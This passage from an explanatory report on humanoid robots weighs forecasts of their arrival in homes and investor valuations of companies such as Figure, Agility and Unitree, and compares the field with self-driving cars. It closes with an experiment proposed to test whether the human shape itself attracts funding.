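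Huang's prediction has a few weeks left to come true and almost certainly won't. Even in simulation, robots controlled by the best language models do badly at chores such as loading a dishwasher, and GXO has not yet earned a return on any humanoid.

Brooks also reports that the head of a humanoid company expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, as many as Morgan Stanley expects worldwide in 2035. The bank expects the robots to reach 10% of American households in 2050.

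Brooks's own record is good, partly because of the form of his predictions. Most entries in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* give a year before which something will not happen, so an invention that never arrives counts as a success. Brooks also scores the predictions himself, and he says some were too optimistic. In 2018 he thought a robot that could help old people wash and get out of bed might arrive as early as 2028, and he now expects it much later.

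Sceptics have been less reliable about what robots can already do. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that many humanoid companies' robots had shown no practical work and could not recharge themselves. By then Agility's Digit had moved 100,000 totes, and UBTech had a robot that changed its own battery. Robots also completed Holson's household tasks much sooner than he expected. Brooks first posted his prediction about hands on social media, then repeated it in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. It will be hard to judge, because he allows that hands may improve markedly and still be "pathetic". It would be testable if it specified a success rate on named tasks.

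The two sides disagree less about home robots than they seem to. Morgan Stanley said in May 2025 that a general-purpose humanoid for the home needed about another decade of progress, which is within about a year of the date Newsroom America attributes to Hurst.

### What investors have paid

*Even in Silicon Valley, skepticism looms over robots* (O'Brien, 2025) cites a McKinsey count of about 50 companies that have each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids, for a total of at least $5 billion. *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (The Next Web, 2026) puts 2025 investment in all robotics and physical AI at $27.6 billion, more than double the year before.

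The table compares humanoid makers with two companies that develop policies for other people's robots. The values for Agility and Unitree come from The Next Web, and the rest come from announcements and press reports at the time.

| Company | What it makes | Valuation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Humanoids and their policies | $39 billion | September 2025 |
| Skild AI | Policies for many kinds of robot | Over $14 billion | January 2026 |
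| Unitree | Humanoids and robot dogs | About $7 billion, before its listing | 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | Policies for many kinds of robot | $5.6 billion | November 2025 |
| Agility | Humanoids | $2.5 billion | June 2026 |

These prices have little to do with sales. Agility's is about 1,400 times its 2025 revenue, while Unitree's is less than 60 times what it earned from humanoids alone. Agility expected its merger and financing to raise more than $620 million but received about $465 million. Shareholders in such deals can take their money back before the merger, and presumably many did.

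Tesla's shareholders also have a large stake in humanoids. Musk said in September 2025 that Optimus would make up about 80% of the company's value (Rogelberg, 2025, *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will*). A year later, Tesla still reported no separate revenue from the robot.

### Warnings of a bubble

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She welcomed the innovation but cautioned that too many very similar products could crowd out research.

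The warning did not slow the industry. Unitree listed its shares nine months later, and shipments kept growing. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that roughly 150 Chinese companies were competing for buyers who mostly said they were not yet satisfied. The overcrowding that worried the agency remained, although it has not yet led to a collapse.

Some company leaders share the concern. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which several called humanoids overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's machines to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. The comparison leaves some room for optimism, since handheld computers later succeeded in a different form.

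### The case for investing early

An investor can expect most humanoid companies to fail and still be right to buy, if the few successes pay enough. The payoff needed depends heavily on how long success takes. Suppose an investor wants a return of 15% a year and thinks a company valued at $2.5 billion has a 10% chance of success and will be worth nothing if it fails. The company must then be worth about $38 billion if success takes three years, or about $100 billion if it takes ten. An investor who wrongly assumes that robots will do every task can overestimate that final value by a factor of twenty, even with a sensible estimate of the odds.

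The same reasoning can also be wrong for investors as a group even when it is sound for each one. If the backers of each of McKinsey's 50 companies assume their company has a 10% chance of dominating the market, their combined estimates imply five dominant companies.

Early investment can produce something useful even if the company fails. Large orders make motors, gears and screws cheaper, and robots of any shape can use those parts. Investment can also pay for data collection. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Goldberg estimates the data shortage at 100,000 years of experience, which 20,000 robots practising day and night would record in five years. One company would own all the data and could vary the tasks, which avoids two of the problems with collecting data from robots at work. But the robots would have to last that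 long, and they would bring in no revenue while they practised.

Defenders of early investment often point to self-driving cars. O'Brien quotes Modar Alaoui, an investor who thinks humanoids are now where those cars were in their early years. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* traces the cars' history from a 1987 talk about one that drove itself near Munich, through a first ride in Google's car in 2012, to a ride in a Waymo taxi in San Francisco in 2026. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so people who dismissed the technology because it missed predicted dates were wrong.

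Many who invested in self-driving cars still lost money. General Motors closed its self-driving taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, and Brooks thinks only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox still matter in the United States. Self-driving engineers also started with a working car, which people had been driving for a century, so they only had to replace the driver. Humanoid makers still have to improve their robots' hands.

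Morgan Stanley argued in 2024 that humanoids would reach the market faster than self-driving cars because they can practise on closed sites without endangering the public. That is a real advantage, but a general-purpose humanoid has dozens of joints and an open-ended list of jobs, compared with a car's three controls and single job. Julian Beard, writing for the bank UBS, expects humanoids to succeed at certain factory and logistics tasks but doubts that they can handle varied, changing work. An investor who agrees with Beard could still back a humanoid company, but at a price that reflects a much smaller market.

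### Whether the shape or the AI attracts the money

The timing of investment in robotics suggests that advances in AI attracted investors more than the human shape did. WABOT-1 had a human shape in 1973, yet Alaoui says that Silicon Valley long considered robots a bad bet and "boring, honestly". Investors became interested after chatbots took off. William Blair's *Race to Infinite Labor The Humanoid Hypothesis* also attributes the rise in robotics investment to advances in AI. Investors have put billions into Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, neither of which makes a human-shaped body.

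The human shape may still influence which robot makers get funding. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, sought venture capital to meet growing demand for its wheeled warehouse robots. Some investors asked why it would build them when everyone knew that humanoids with two arms and two legs would take over most human jobs in two years. In Brooks's experience, some humanoid companies had reached valuations in the billions before shipping a product.

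The investors' question would make sense only if better AI helped humanoids but not two-armed robots on wheels. However, we know of the question only from Brooks's recollection of meetings where he was competing for money, and investors often ask hostile questions to see how a founder answers. Figure's high valuation doesn't show whether investors confuse shape with ability either, because they are buying a control policy and a body together.

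An experiment could separate the appeal of the humanoid shape from investors' interest in AI. Researchers could send investors proposals with identical test results, sales, costs and staff, but show some a picture of a humanoid and others a wheeled robot with two arms. Both robots would have to be able to do the listed jobs, so that legs offered no practical advantage. If the humanoid version drew more meetings or higher offers, the shape itself would be attracting money. Funding records could provide a second test. When a company releases a better control policy that runs on many bodies, investors who are betting on AI should become more interested in both wheeled robots and humanoids.
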